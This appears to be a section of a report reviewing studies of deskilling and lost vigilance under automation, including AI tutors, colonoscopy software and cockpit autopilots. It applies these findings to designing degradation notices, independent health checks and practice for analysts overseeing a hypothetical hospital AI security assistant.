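Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three online experiments. In the first two, people worked through fraction problems, and some of them, chosen at random, had the language model GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had the solution to each problem, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 11 or 12 problems the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone. The third experiment used reading passages, with five questions before the AI was removed and three after. People could skip any question.

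| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after removal (had AI / never had it) | Skipped after removal (had AI / never had it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

People who had used the AI solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. The evidence that they gave up more readily is weaker, because the difference in how often people skipped problems was not statistically significant in the second and largest experiment. If the AI had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 24% of the time.

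The first experiment also has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people without the AI (26%) but only 6 of the 191 who had it (3%), presumably because the AI had solved the problems for the weaker participants. If the AI group started with the same share of weak participants, about 44 of them stayed in the analysis. If those 44 had solved none of the final problems, the group would have averaged about 56% even if the AI had done no harm. It actually averaged 57%. That assumption is extreme, but under it the exclusions alone could account for the whole gap.

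In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues used a short test, taken before anyone had the AI, to decide whom to exclude, and they lost about 12% of one group and 13% of the other. They also gave the people without AI a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared when the other group's AI did. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the smaller figure is probably a better estimate of the effect on fractions.

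These experiments can detect reduced effort but not deskilling, because people don't forget how to add fractions in 15 minutes. They also pick up the effect of missed practice, since the people without AI had been solving problems themselves and seeing the right answer after each mistake. Giving up explains only part of the gap in the second experiment. People who had used the AI solved roughly 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% for the others.

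People were paid the same however many problems they solved, so they lost no money by skipping. An analyst who suspects a break-in has far more reason to persist. Liu and colleagues also say they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study in which people checked claims with an AI's help. Their accuracy on new claims immediately after AI use fell over several weeks. This is consistent with an effect that builds up, but the decline could also have happened because people were tiring of the study.

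How well people worked without the AI seemed to depend on how they had used it. In the second experiment, 61% of those who had the AI said they mainly asked it for answers, 27% said they asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they did not use it. Once the AI was gone, people who had asked for answers solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%. People who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the group that never had the AI.

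People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so the results don't establish that hints are safe and answers are not. Those who had the AI but didn't use it solved 89% of the problems, compared with 77% for people who never had access to it. The unused sidebar is unlikely to have improved their arithmetic, so they were probably better at fractions or more motivated to begin with. Their scores on the earlier test did not differ significantly from the others', but that test had only three easy problems and could not detect small differences in skill. The same kind of difference may explain some of the contrast between hints and answers.

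### An experiment that found no harm

Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, had 1,174 adults in Argentina answer an email from an imaginary boss. The participants had to work out from a short report what was going wrong in a business, such as a cafeteria, and propose a solution. The researchers again chose at random who had an AI assistant. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the case without the assistant.

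People who had used the assistant did no worse on these questions than people who had worked alone. Among those with less education, people who had used it did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. The gain for people with more education was smaller and not statistically significant.

The two results conflict less than they appear to, because people were tested on different tasks after the AI was removed. Liu and colleagues gave people new problems. Cruces and colleagues asked people to explain the cause of the problem they had just handled and to recall facts about it, so anyone who had read a good answer from the AI could repeat it. Cruces and colleagues acknowledge this and avoid calling the benefit "learning". At the hospital, their test would be like asking the analyst to explain an intrusion that the assistant had just described. Liu and colleagues' fractions test would be like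 giving the analyst the next intrusion to investigate alone.

Pay also differed. The Argentine participants could earn up to about $18 in gift cards depending on their performance, including their answers after the AI was removed. If much of the harm in the fraction experiments came from reduced effort, this reward may have prevented it in Argentina. None of these experiments varied the reward, so this is a guess, though it would be easy to test.

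Cruces and colleagues found that, among people who got a lot of help from the assistant, those who spent little time on the task wrote emails as good as those who spent longer. But they did far worse on the later questions, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. More conscientious people may simply have spent longer, so the extra time itself may not explain the difference. Even so, a manager could not have told from the emails alone who understood the case, and a hospital that judges its analysts by the reports they write with the assistant would have the same difficulty.

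### When promised help does not arrive

An experiment with 71 students at a university in the American Midwest comes closest to testing the effect of plans. One group worked without AI, another had ChatGPT throughout, and a third expected ChatGPT but lost it to a simulated computer fault. All three groups did timed exercises in verbal reasoning, quantitative reasoning and writing.

In the preliminary results, the students who lost the promised help wrote significantly less and took longer than those who had never expected any. A single session is too short for deskilling to explain this. The students may have planned to let ChatGPT do the writing and had to start again. However, the comparison group had neither expected help nor been interrupted. A group interrupted by a fault unrelated to AI would show how much of the delay came from the interruption alone. Scores on the verbal exercises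 did not differ between the three groups, so the students who lost help did not do worse at everything.

Afterwards, the experimenters offered the students a chance to improve their answers with what they called an advanced AI model, which gave wrong answers. Students who had lost ChatGPT were more likely to replace their own work with these wrong answers. It is unclear from the preliminary report whether they were compared with students who never expected help, students who had it throughout, or both. This matters because students who had ChatGPT throughout did better on the quantitative exercises and so may have had less reason to change their answers.

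The study had only about 24 students in each group, so the finding is preliminary but worth following up. If it also holds for operators, the hours after an outage would need particular care. An analyst who had struggled through the night without the assistant might accept whatever it reported once it came back, including errors caused by the fault behind the outage.

### Two studies of colonoscopy

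Some evidence comes from doctors doing their real work. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the video and mark suspicious spots on the screen. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients prevent more cancers, so this share, the *adenoma detection rate*, is the usual measure of quality.

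Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. In colonoscopies done without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the software was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

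Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They found no significant change between the first and last phases.

| | Budzyń and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
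|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Colonoscopies without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| AI during the second measurement | Still in use on other days | Removed |
| What counted as a success | At least one adenoma of any size | At least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more |
| Success rate without AI | 28.4%, then 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3%, then 27.2%. Less experienced: 31.9%, then 36.3% |

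The Polish result may be partly due to changes unrelated to AI. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had a colonoscopy, or how long the doctors spent inspecting the colon. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for American specialists, considers the missing inspection times important because doctors find less when they hurry.

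Another reason for caution is that doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Their vigilance may have fallen so far that the software could not make up for it. But a busier clinic or a different mix of patients would also lower the rate, both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues prefer the first explanation and suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse.

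Even if AI caused the whole decline, the doctors may not have lost skill. They had almost 28 years' experience on average. Budzyń and colleagues argue against a natural drift in ability by saying that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in a few months, but that is also a reason to doubt that the doctors were deskilled in the same period. They suggest instead that doctors become less motivated, less focused and less responsible without the AI, which is closer to reduced effort than to lost skill.

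In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors are instead shifting their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills doctors need when the AI fails. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and two colleagues called the study hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

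The Norwegian study was better able to detect a lasting loss, because the doctors had stopped using the AI altogether. Pedersen and colleagues think the Polish decline may have been temporary, present only while doctors alternate between working with and without AI. For the experienced doctors, the average date of colonoscopies in the last phase was about four months after the average date of those with AI. A brief decline could have passed within that time, or practice could have reversed it.

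The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have had little to lose. The software did not improve their results while they had it, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some of them disliked it. If they never came to rely on it, their results are weak evidence of what happens when people who do rely on an assistant lose it.

The two studies also measured success differently, which could explain some of the difference in their results. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which most of the software's benefit came from finding small adenomas. If doctors leave the smallest growths to the software, their own search for those growths should suffer most. The Polish study would count such misses, but the Norwegian one ignored polyps under 5 millimetres. Small growths matter less because they are less likely to be dangerous,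 and in Poland the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed.

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change, but they did not rule out a decline. Their margin of error for the experienced doctors runs from about 23% to about 31%. The high end would be a rise, and the low end would be a fall of five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced group was smaller, with 476 colonoscopies in the last phase instead of the planned 688, and three of its seven doctors did 25 or fewer. These seven doctors also gained experience during the study, which could have hidden some harm from the AI.

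A Japanese study weakens the idea that alternating between working with and without AI is enough to cause a decline in skill. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a hospital put detection software in half of its examination rooms for three years, and adenoma detection did not fall in the other rooms. However, Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons. Such improvement could have masked a modest loss.

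The Polish study was the only direct evidence Sánchez's literature search found on doctors' unaided skill after AI use, and Sánchez considers it an early signal that does not show lasting loss. The Norwegian and Japanese results support that caution. A drop in vigilance on days without AI is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that colonoscopists who use AI permanently lose the ability to find adenomas.

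### Pilots without the autopilot

Airline pilots have had automation for much longer, so their skills have had more time to fade. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a full simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, most of them in highly automated aircraft.

Casner and colleagues separated the skills of reading the instruments and moving the controls from the thinking that flying requires. Only two of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the *flight director* off (the flight director is a display that tells the pilot which way to steer). Yet the group's instrument and control skills were still mostly intact. During the approach to land, for example, the pilots kept to every assigned altitude.

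Pilots sometimes did worse with some of the automation on than with none. When they abandoned a landing and climbed away, pilots steering by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on strayed from the assigned speed in 12 of 32 cases, compared with 2 of 32 when those were also off. Casner and colleagues suggest that hand-flying skills were more easily overwhelmed in this hurried phase of flight. The pilots may also have misunderstood how the automatic throttle behaved without the autopilot, which Casner and colleagues suggest as a possible reason for similar errors earlier in the flight.

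In Casner and colleagues' study, the pilots made more frequent and more serious mistakes when keeping track of their position, deciding what to do next and recognising failures than when handling the aircraft. The researchers had them navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer or its map, something none of them practised. They also secretly disabled the warnings for failed instruments and then introduced three faults. One made every airspeed display wrong in the same way, so comparing the displays would not reveal it.

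The results match an older finding. According to Casner and colleagues, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots in a 1971 experiment and then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots had kept their well-learned handling skills but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and recognising abnormal situations.

The 747 pilots were still flying, however, and could have stayed mentally involved by following what the computers were doing. Casner and colleagues asked them about every two minutes what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on, compared with 7% when they flew from the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more often while the automation was working tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. Staying mentally involved may therefore preserve these skills, although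 pilots who were already less able might also have daydreamed more.

The pilots were probably trying when they made these mistakes, since they had volunteered and knew that researchers were watching. The study is therefore better evidence about ability than the fraction experiments are. But Casner and colleagues tested each pilot in a single day and had no earlier scores or comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so they could show which skills were weak but not how strong those skills had once been.

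Later accounts have not always kept to this. In *Use It or Lose It*, a Flight Safety Foundation article, Werfelman (2015) reported that heavy use of automation "causes pilots to lose proficiency" in some thinking skills, a stronger claim than the study's design supports. In their reply about the colonoscopy study, Budzyń and two colleagues wrote that excessive automation had diminished pilots' manual skills, citing a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann. Casner and colleagues had also found hand-flying skills somewhat rusty and thought they might merit more practice, but they saw the larger problem in pilots' thinking skills.

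An analyst at the hospital is unlikely to forget how to disconnect a laptop from the network. But the work the assistant has taken over is mostly recognising what is abnormal and deciding what to look at next, the kind of skill the pilots had kept least well.

### People who learn with the AI from the start

All 16 pilots had learned to fly by hand before automation took over. Bainbridge worried about later generations of operators, who may never have learned such manual skills.

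The best evidence on learners comes from schools. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes an experiment with about 1,000 high-school students, in which Bastani and colleagues (2025) randomly chose some to have unrestricted access to GPT-4 while practising mathematics. Those students did 48% better in practice than students without it, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* adds that a version of the AI designed to guide students largely removed the harm. It also cites an experiment by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which programmers who had AI while using an unfamiliar software library showed less mastery of it afterwards.

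In these experiments people learned less, which is different from losing a skill they already had. An employer might not notice at first that people are learning less, because work done with the AI looks better than before.

The evidence on trainee doctors is more encouraging. In Norway, the less experienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of patients while they had the software, up from 31.9%. Pedersen and colleagues had expected them to keep this improvement, but found no significant gain or loss once the software was gone. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report that doctors who trained with such software later performed better on their own than doctors who trained without it. They studied only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain the result.

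The contrast may arise because the tools leave learners different amounts of work. Colonoscopy software marks a spot on the screen, but the trainee must still look at it, judge it and remove it, so the spot becomes an example to learn from. A chatbot that supplies the answer to a fraction problem can leave the student with nothing to work out. A security assistant could resemble either, depending on its design. If it closes most alerts without showing them to anyone, a new analyst gets neither practice nor examples.

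## What should a system tell people when its monitoring is reduced?

The Zurich controller knew that his radar was in a reduced mode, but not that the mode had removed his earliest warning of a collision. The hospital's analyst could be in the same position if fault notices describe the software's state but not what the analyst can no longer see.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) contains guidelines for judging whether a reactor's crew could detect and handle faults in the digital systems that measure and control the reactor. It updates *The Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems on Human-system Interfaces* (O'Hara, Gunther and Martinez-Guridi, 2010), a report from Brookhaven National Laboratory. The guidelines are recommendations informed by experiments, plant incidents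 and expert review. Their development did not include a trial comparing control rooms that follow them with control rooms that do not.

### Two notices for one fault

At 02:10 the program that collects logs from Wards 4 and 7 stops, and the assistant goes on reading the other wards. Suppose the analyst's screen then shows this:

> Warning: log ingestion degraded (error 5031). Some features may be unavailable.

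The notice is accurate, but the analyst can't tell from it whether there is anything to do. A better one would read:

> The assistant has not monitored Wards 4 and 7 since 02:10. It cannot raise alerts about logins or file changes there. The screens for those wards show data from 02:10. Data for all other wards is up to date. Every 30 minutes, check the login server's own records for logins to Wards 4 and 7 from outside the hospital (instructions attached). Technicians expect to restore the logs by 04:00 and will update this notice at 03:00.

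The wards come first because the analyst has to decide where to look. The start time matters because the analyst may have taken the silence after 02:10 as a good sign and now needs to recheck that period.

The system should state the age of its data in a separate sentence, because a screen that has stopped updating can look like one with no changes to show. The NRC cites a chemical plant where a disturbance overloaded the control computer until it stopped updating the screens. The operators didn't know this and kept moving valves while they waited for the screens to respond. The valves ended up fully open or fully closed, which made the disturbance worse and led to an emergency shutdown.

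An analyst who can read 60 alerts an hour can't replace the assistant, even for two wards, so the notice should list only the most dangerous activity to check by hand. It should also give an estimated repair time to help the analyst decide whether to wake a colleague. If the technicians can't estimate one, they can at least say when the next update will come.

The hospital also needs a notice when service returns. If the assistant resumes with the newest events, every ward will appear to be covered again, but nobody will have examined what happened on the two wards between 02:10 and 04:00. The notice should state whether the assistant has read the events from that gap.

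The NRC recommends marking individual readings differently depending on whether they passed a validity check, failed it or could not be checked. An email filter could similarly put a "not scanned" label on any message it had no time to scan, which the reader would see when deciding whether to open it. Without the label, the message would look just like one that passed, and the reader would take the lack of a warning as a clean result.

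### Ways to detect reduced monitoring

The hospital can't send a good notice until something detects the fault. Each of the usual detection methods can miss faults that another would catch.

| Method | What it shows | Faults it catches | Faults it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat | The program is running | A crash or a lost connection | An assistant that runs but detects less |
| Data timestamps | The age of the newest event from each source | Frozen screens, stopped logs, long delays | Fresh data that are wrong or incomplete |
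| Test events | Whether an imitation threat produces an alert | A break anywhere between the ward and the analyst's screen | Trouble with other kinds of threat or in untested wards |
| Coverage display | Which sources and checks are active | Missing wards, rules that someone switched off | An assistant that reads everything but recognises less |
| Visible backlog | How many events are waiting, and for how long | Overload that makes events queue | Overload that makes the assistant discard events |
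| Persistent mode indicator | The setting in use | A reduced mode that someone chose | A change that the system has not registered |

A heartbeat signal might come from a small program that keeps running while the part that detects threats is stuck. FirstEnergy's computers kept collecting measurements after the alarm program had stalled, so a heartbeat from the collecting part would have wrongly indicated that the system was working. It is safer to send the signal only when the assistant has finished examining an event.

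Timestamps have a similar weakness. The NRC suggests that a running clock on a display can show that the display is working, but the clock can keep running when the data is old. The analyst needs to know when the newest event shown happened on the ward, which may be long before the screen last refreshed.

A coverage display depends on a correct list of what the assistant should be watching. If the hospital opens a new ward and nobody adds it to the list, the display won't show that the ward is unmonitored. A backlog counter should also count discarded events, because an assistant that discards events can have a short queue.

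A test event is a harmless imitation of a threat, such as a login from abroad to a dummy account. It follows the same route as a real threat and should produce an alert. At the rates assumed earlier, a working assistant misses 5% of threats and a degraded one misses 80%, so a missed test is 16 times as likely if the assistant is degraded. An analyst who thinks there is a 5% chance that the assistant is degraded should raise that estimate to 46% after one missed test and 93% after two. A hundred hours without an alert raised it only to 10%. If the assistant catches the first test, the estimate falls to about 1%.

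These figures assume that each test is a fair and independent sample of the threats that matter. Repeating one familiar imitation login adds little evidence, and a test on Ward 2 can't show that Ward 4's logs are missing.

The NRC describes a simulator study at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway in which two crews each handled five accidents, four of them with missing or false readings. The crews noticed the bad readings in most cases. Typically someone pointed out a suspect reading to the whole crew, who then compared it with other instruments. Sometimes a crew improvised a test by doing something that should have changed a reading, such as opening a valve, and saw that it stayed the same. Even when the crews detected a fault, they needed extra time to work out what was wrong. Two crews are too few to show how often professionals miss such faults.

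The operators in that study trusted the displays less when readings were wrong than when they were missing. This supports leaving a missing reading blank, or marking it "no data since 02:10", instead of showing the last known value or a reassuring zero.

### Why the health check must be independent

The fault that degrades an AI assistant's monitoring may also make its reports about itself wrong. If an analyst asks a language model whether it is working properly, the answer comes from the same model and the same data. If a ward's logs stop reaching the model, it may be unable to tell whether the logs are missing or the ward is quiet.

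Simpler equipment can also fail to show that it is degraded. At the Perry nuclear plant in Ohio in 2007, a power supply for the system that controlled the reactor's water had weakened until it could not carry the full load, but its status light still showed that it was working normally. When a second power supply failed, the pumps lost power to their controls and the reactor shut down because the water level was low. The NRC warns designers that self-diagnostics may find only the faults they were designed to find.

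An experiment by Reising and Sanderson, which the NRC also describes, shows why it matters which data a check uses. A computer might calculate the inflow to a tank from sensors for the water level and the outflow. If the level sensor drifts upwards, the calculated inflow rises too, and the display plausibly shows the tank filling up. A separate inflow sensor would show that the inflow had not risen. The *Royal Majesty*'s position alarm failed for much the same reason.

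Reising and Sanderson had 44 students diagnose faults in a simulated pasteurising plant. Some had a conventional diagram of the plant, and others had a graphical display designed to show how the measurements were related. For half the students with each display, every value came from its own sensor, while for the other half the computer calculated some of the values. Students with the graphical display and the full set of sensors did best, and those with the same display and fewer sensors did worst. Every group except the best got fewer than half of its diagnoses right. The students were not trained operators and the plant was simple, but the result is a reason to avoid a polished coverage screen whose figures all come from the assistant.

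The hospital could add an independent check quite cheaply. The network equipment on each ward can count the events it sends, and a separate program can compare that count with the number the assistant has read. The program should send its notices by a different route from the assistant's, and it needs its own heartbeat, a regular signal that shows it is still running.

At one nuclear plant, the overhead alarm display locked up and the crew did not notice for more than an hour. An operator discovered the failure when a separate printer printed an alarm but the matching panel stayed dark. The plant had no procedure for losing its alarms, and nobody had trained the operators to check routinely that the display was working.

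Engineers can look for such gaps before an accident. O'Hara and colleagues traced what a control-room crew would see in each of 22 ways that one valve controller could fail. Five of the failures would end automatic control without sounding an alarm, though the information would appear somewhere on the displays. The other 17 would weaken automatic control without ending it, and eight of those would not show on the displays at all. The study covers a single controller, so the proportions may not apply elsewhere, but a hospital could do the same exercise with its assistant in a few meetings.

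Old test results are harder to rely on when the assistant is an AI agent. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent that remembers earlier work can change from week to week without anyone declaring an update. They suggest setting conditions under which a test result expires. The coverage display could show when the assistant last passed each test and mark any result that is too old.

### Showing people how uncertain the automation is

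An assistant may also have working equipment and complete data but face conditions that make mistakes more likely. Researchers have tested, mostly in driving simulators, whether people make good use of information about such conditions.

*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) summarises two earlier experiments. *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction* (Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, 2013) tested a simple drawing of an uncertain face, shown to drivers when the automation's assessment of the situation was uncertain. Drivers who saw it kept more time between themselves and a collision. Helldin and colleagues (2013) showed drivers seven bars, one for each level of uncertainty. These drivers spent longer looking away from the road and doing other things, yet they took over faster when they had to. This suggests that, with good information, people can tell when it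 is safe not to watch.

Kunze and colleagues gave 34 drivers a 20-minute motorway journey in a simulated self-driving car, with a visual search task to do on a tablet. Half of them also had a drawing of a beating heart on the instrument panel, which showed how uncertain the car was. It beat 50 times a minute in clear weather and up to 140 in thick fog, which interferes with a self-driving car's sensors. The journey ended in thick fog, with the car asking the driver to take control seven seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle.

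| Measure | With the heart display | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about the traffic, midway through | 46 of 68 | 33 of 68 |
| Time to first response after the request | 2.1 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Closest the car came to a collision | 2.8 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Effort, on a scale of one to seven | 5.5 | 3.7 |

The difference in first response was not statistically significant, but the other three differences were. The benefit therefore seems to have come mainly from what the drivers already knew when the request arrived. In the 40 seconds of thick fog before the request, drivers with the display looked at the tablet for 22 percentage points less of the time than in the clear stretch just before the fog, and at the road for 22 points more. Drivers without the display could see the fog just as well but did not significantly change where they looked.

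The evidence on awareness is weaker than it looks in the table. Each driver answered four questions, but the statistical test treated all 136 answers as if they came from different people. A few attentive drivers could account for much of the gap.

The experiment's design also favored the display. The researchers made the displayed heart beat fastest in the thickest fog and staged the failure there, so drivers with the display effectively got a 40-second warning. A real car could fail while it calculates that nothing is wrong, and a slow, calm heartbeat might then make its driver less ready than no display would. Kunze and colleagues did not test that case.

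The display also took up attention. Drivers with the display completed fewer search tasks, even in clear weather, and spent about 12% of their time before the takeover looking at it. They particularly disliked having to keep checking it for changes. At the same rate, an analyst on an eight-hour shift would look at a health display for nearly an hour. Kunze and colleagues cite a longer simulator study in which drivers missed changes on a display of this kind, and recommend displays that people can notice without looking straight at them.

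Gaube and colleagues suggest that AI agents may need to communicate uncertainty for people to oversee them effectively, but this comes from a framework they did not test. An earlier experiment by Mercado and colleagues, in 2016, found benefits when a software agent that helped people manage several unmanned vehicles was more open about how it worked. The driving results transfer only partly to the hospital, because a driver can see the fog but the analyst can't see the events that the assistant has withheld. A confidence score on every alert would not help, because a threat that the assistant has missed has no alert to carry a score. The analyst needs to know how uncertain the assistant is about the traffic it did not flag.

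### When people stop reading the notices

People may learn to ignore notices that appear often and rarely matter, just as false alarms weakened compliance in the joystick experiment. A large hospital network will nearly always have something out of order, so a status light that turns amber for any fault would be amber nearly all year and give the analyst no information.

Suppose the hospital's assistant is degraded in 50 hours out of 1,000, and a separate program sends it a test event every hour. If the assistant misses one, the program immediately sends another. The hospital could set the threshold for notifying the analyst at the first miss or the second. As before, an hourly check by hand gains 70 on balance when the assistant is degraded and loses 5 when it is working properly.

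| Notice sent after | True notices | False notices | Share that are true | Net saving if the analyst acts on every notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One missed test | 40 | About 48 | 46% | About 2,560 |
| Two missed tests | 32 | About 2 | 93% | About 2,230 |

An analyst who acted on every notice would do better with the lower threshold, even though more than half of its notices are false. But the stricter system would be better if the analyst ignored more than about 13% of the lower threshold's notices and still acted on every notice from the stricter system. Waiting for a second miss also does little harm when a fault lasts all night, because the program tries again each hour. On these figures, the stricter system would flag such a fault within three hours 95% of the time. Since the second test takes seconds and doesn't interrupt anyone, the stricter system is probably the better choice unless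 even a short gap would be very dangerous.

Repeated notices about one continuing fault are easier to avoid. The hospital can interrupt the analyst once when the fault starts, keep a mark on the screen while it lasts, and interrupt again only if it gets worse or ends.

The NRC recommends grading notices by how urgently the operator must act, with an alarm for anything that needs immediate action, and sending each notice to the people who can use it. At the hospital, the grades might look like this:

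| Loss of monitoring | Who gets the notice | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Logs from the office printers | Technicians | An entry in their work queue |
| A 20-minute backlog on ordinary wards | The analyst | A mark that stays on the main screen |
| Logs from the backups or patient records | The analyst and the technicians | An alarm, then a mark that stays on the screen |

The grade should depend on what an intruder could do unseen, and the volume of missing data is a poor guide to that. The printers might produce a fifth of all events and the backup server one in a thousand, but losing monitoring of the backup server is far more serious. Someone who knows the hospital has to set the grades in advance, because the assistant's supplier won't know which machines matter most.

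Small losses can also combine. If the assistant monitors the backup server through two separate sources of logs, it can still do so after losing one, so people may put off the repair. Losing the other source would then leave the assistant unable to monitor the server at all. The NRC therefore includes loss of a spare among the conditions that a display should show, even though everything still works. A mark on the screen is enough until the second source fails.

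A system needs both an alarm when its monitoring is reduced and a display that shows the reduction for as long as it lasts. People may miss a brief alarm, such as the one-second chirp on the *Royal Majesty*, or come on shift after it. Someone who is writing a report may not read a display for hours, and the valve controller's five failures without an alarm might have gone unread in the same way. Silencing the alarm should not clear the display, so that an analyst who arrives at six can see that the assistant has not watched Wards 4 and 7 since 02:10.

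## How can people be kept ready before a failure?

A notice that the assistant has stopped monitoring Wards 4 and 7 helps only if the analyst can still find an intruder there without the assistant. The hospital has to maintain that ability while the assistant is working normally. Some measures keep the analyst's attention on the network, some maintain the analyst's understanding of what is happening there, and others preserve the skill of investigating by hand. A measure that helps with one may do little for the others.

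### Dividing the work

When the hospital sets up the assistant, it decides how much of the job the analyst keeps. Endsley and Kaber reported their experiment with the coloured boxes most fully in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). The students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and paid a penalty for each one that reached the centre. They could not eliminate them all, so they needed a strategy. Three of the ten divisions show the trade-offs:

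| Division of work | Boxes eliminated while the automation worked | Recovery when it stopped | Understanding of the situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student plans and chooses, and shares the carrying out | Many | Better | Poorer |
| The student plans and chooses, and the computer works through a queue | Many | Worse | Poorer |
| Both plan, and the computer chooses and carries out | Fewer | Worse | Better |

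The first two differ only in who carried out the choices. Students who had queued boxes for the computer took longer to regain control when it stopped, and then dealt with fewer boxes by hand. Kaber and Endsley suggest that planning ahead had drawn their attention away from what was on the screen. Taking part in each action seems to have kept students ready to act, without a large loss of output.

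It did not preserve understanding, perhaps because students who also had to choose had less time to look at the boxes. A hospital may need one measure to help its analyst understand the night's traffic and another to keep the analyst ready to act.

The students worked in ten-minute trials, so the results don't show how skills fade over months. It is also uncertain how far the findings apply to professionals. The nuclear crews that Jamieson and Skraaning studied did not perform measurably worse with more automation, but Wickens and colleagues point out that the crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased.

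### Handing the task back for a while

*Adaptive automation* changes how work is divided between people and machines during a task. One version periodically returns a task to the person. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation similar to the one described earlier, with three half-hour sessions. In one group, everyone took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, only those who had been monitoring poorly did. The control groups never took over.

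For the first 40 minutes, every group caught few of the software's failures. After the ten minutes of manual work, both groups that had used the scheme caught significantly more. The manual work probably restored attention more than skill, since watching a gauge takes little skill. The experiment ended 40 minutes later, so it can't show how often an analyst would need to work manually during an eight-hour shift.

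*The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* reports a less encouraging result from thirty people who did a control task and watched gauges while the automation ran for between none and all of the time. The amount of automated time had little effect on their awareness or their performance in the main task. It mostly changed how heavy the workload felt and how well they monitored the gauges. Handing a task back to people may therefore remind them to watch something they have neglected without improving their understanding of everything else.

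*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013) also argues that regularly switching control between people and automation is a problematic long-term strategy because of the drawbacks of taking, giving up and resuming control. The hospital could reduce these drawbacks by handing the analyst one ward for an hour instead of the whole network for ten minutes. If 20 wards produce 1,000 alerts an hour, one ward produces about 50, which the analyst has time to read.

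Adaptive automation can also give people more help when they are struggling. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, had people supervise a robot aircraft and a ground vehicle while watching a map for icons that moved. In one condition, the computer helped identify targets only if the person was noticing too few of the moves. People noticed more moves and found the work less demanding than when the help was always on. This kind of help suits an analyst during a surge, but it preserves attention by removing work, so the analyst gets no practice in doing that work.

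### Practice and drills

Attention may recover in ten minutes, but skills need regular practice. Some of the clearest evidence on how often to practise comes from cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which many people learn but few ever use. *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills* reports a randomised trial in which 167 participants practised briefly on a manikin that showed them how well they were doing.

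| Practice interval | Share who performed excellent CPR |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

Practice sessions can be very short. In *Effects of monthly practice on nursing students' CPR psychomotor skill performance*, students who practised for six minutes a month kept or improved their skills over a year. Between the ninth and twelfth months, the control group became significantly worse at compressing the chest deeply enough.

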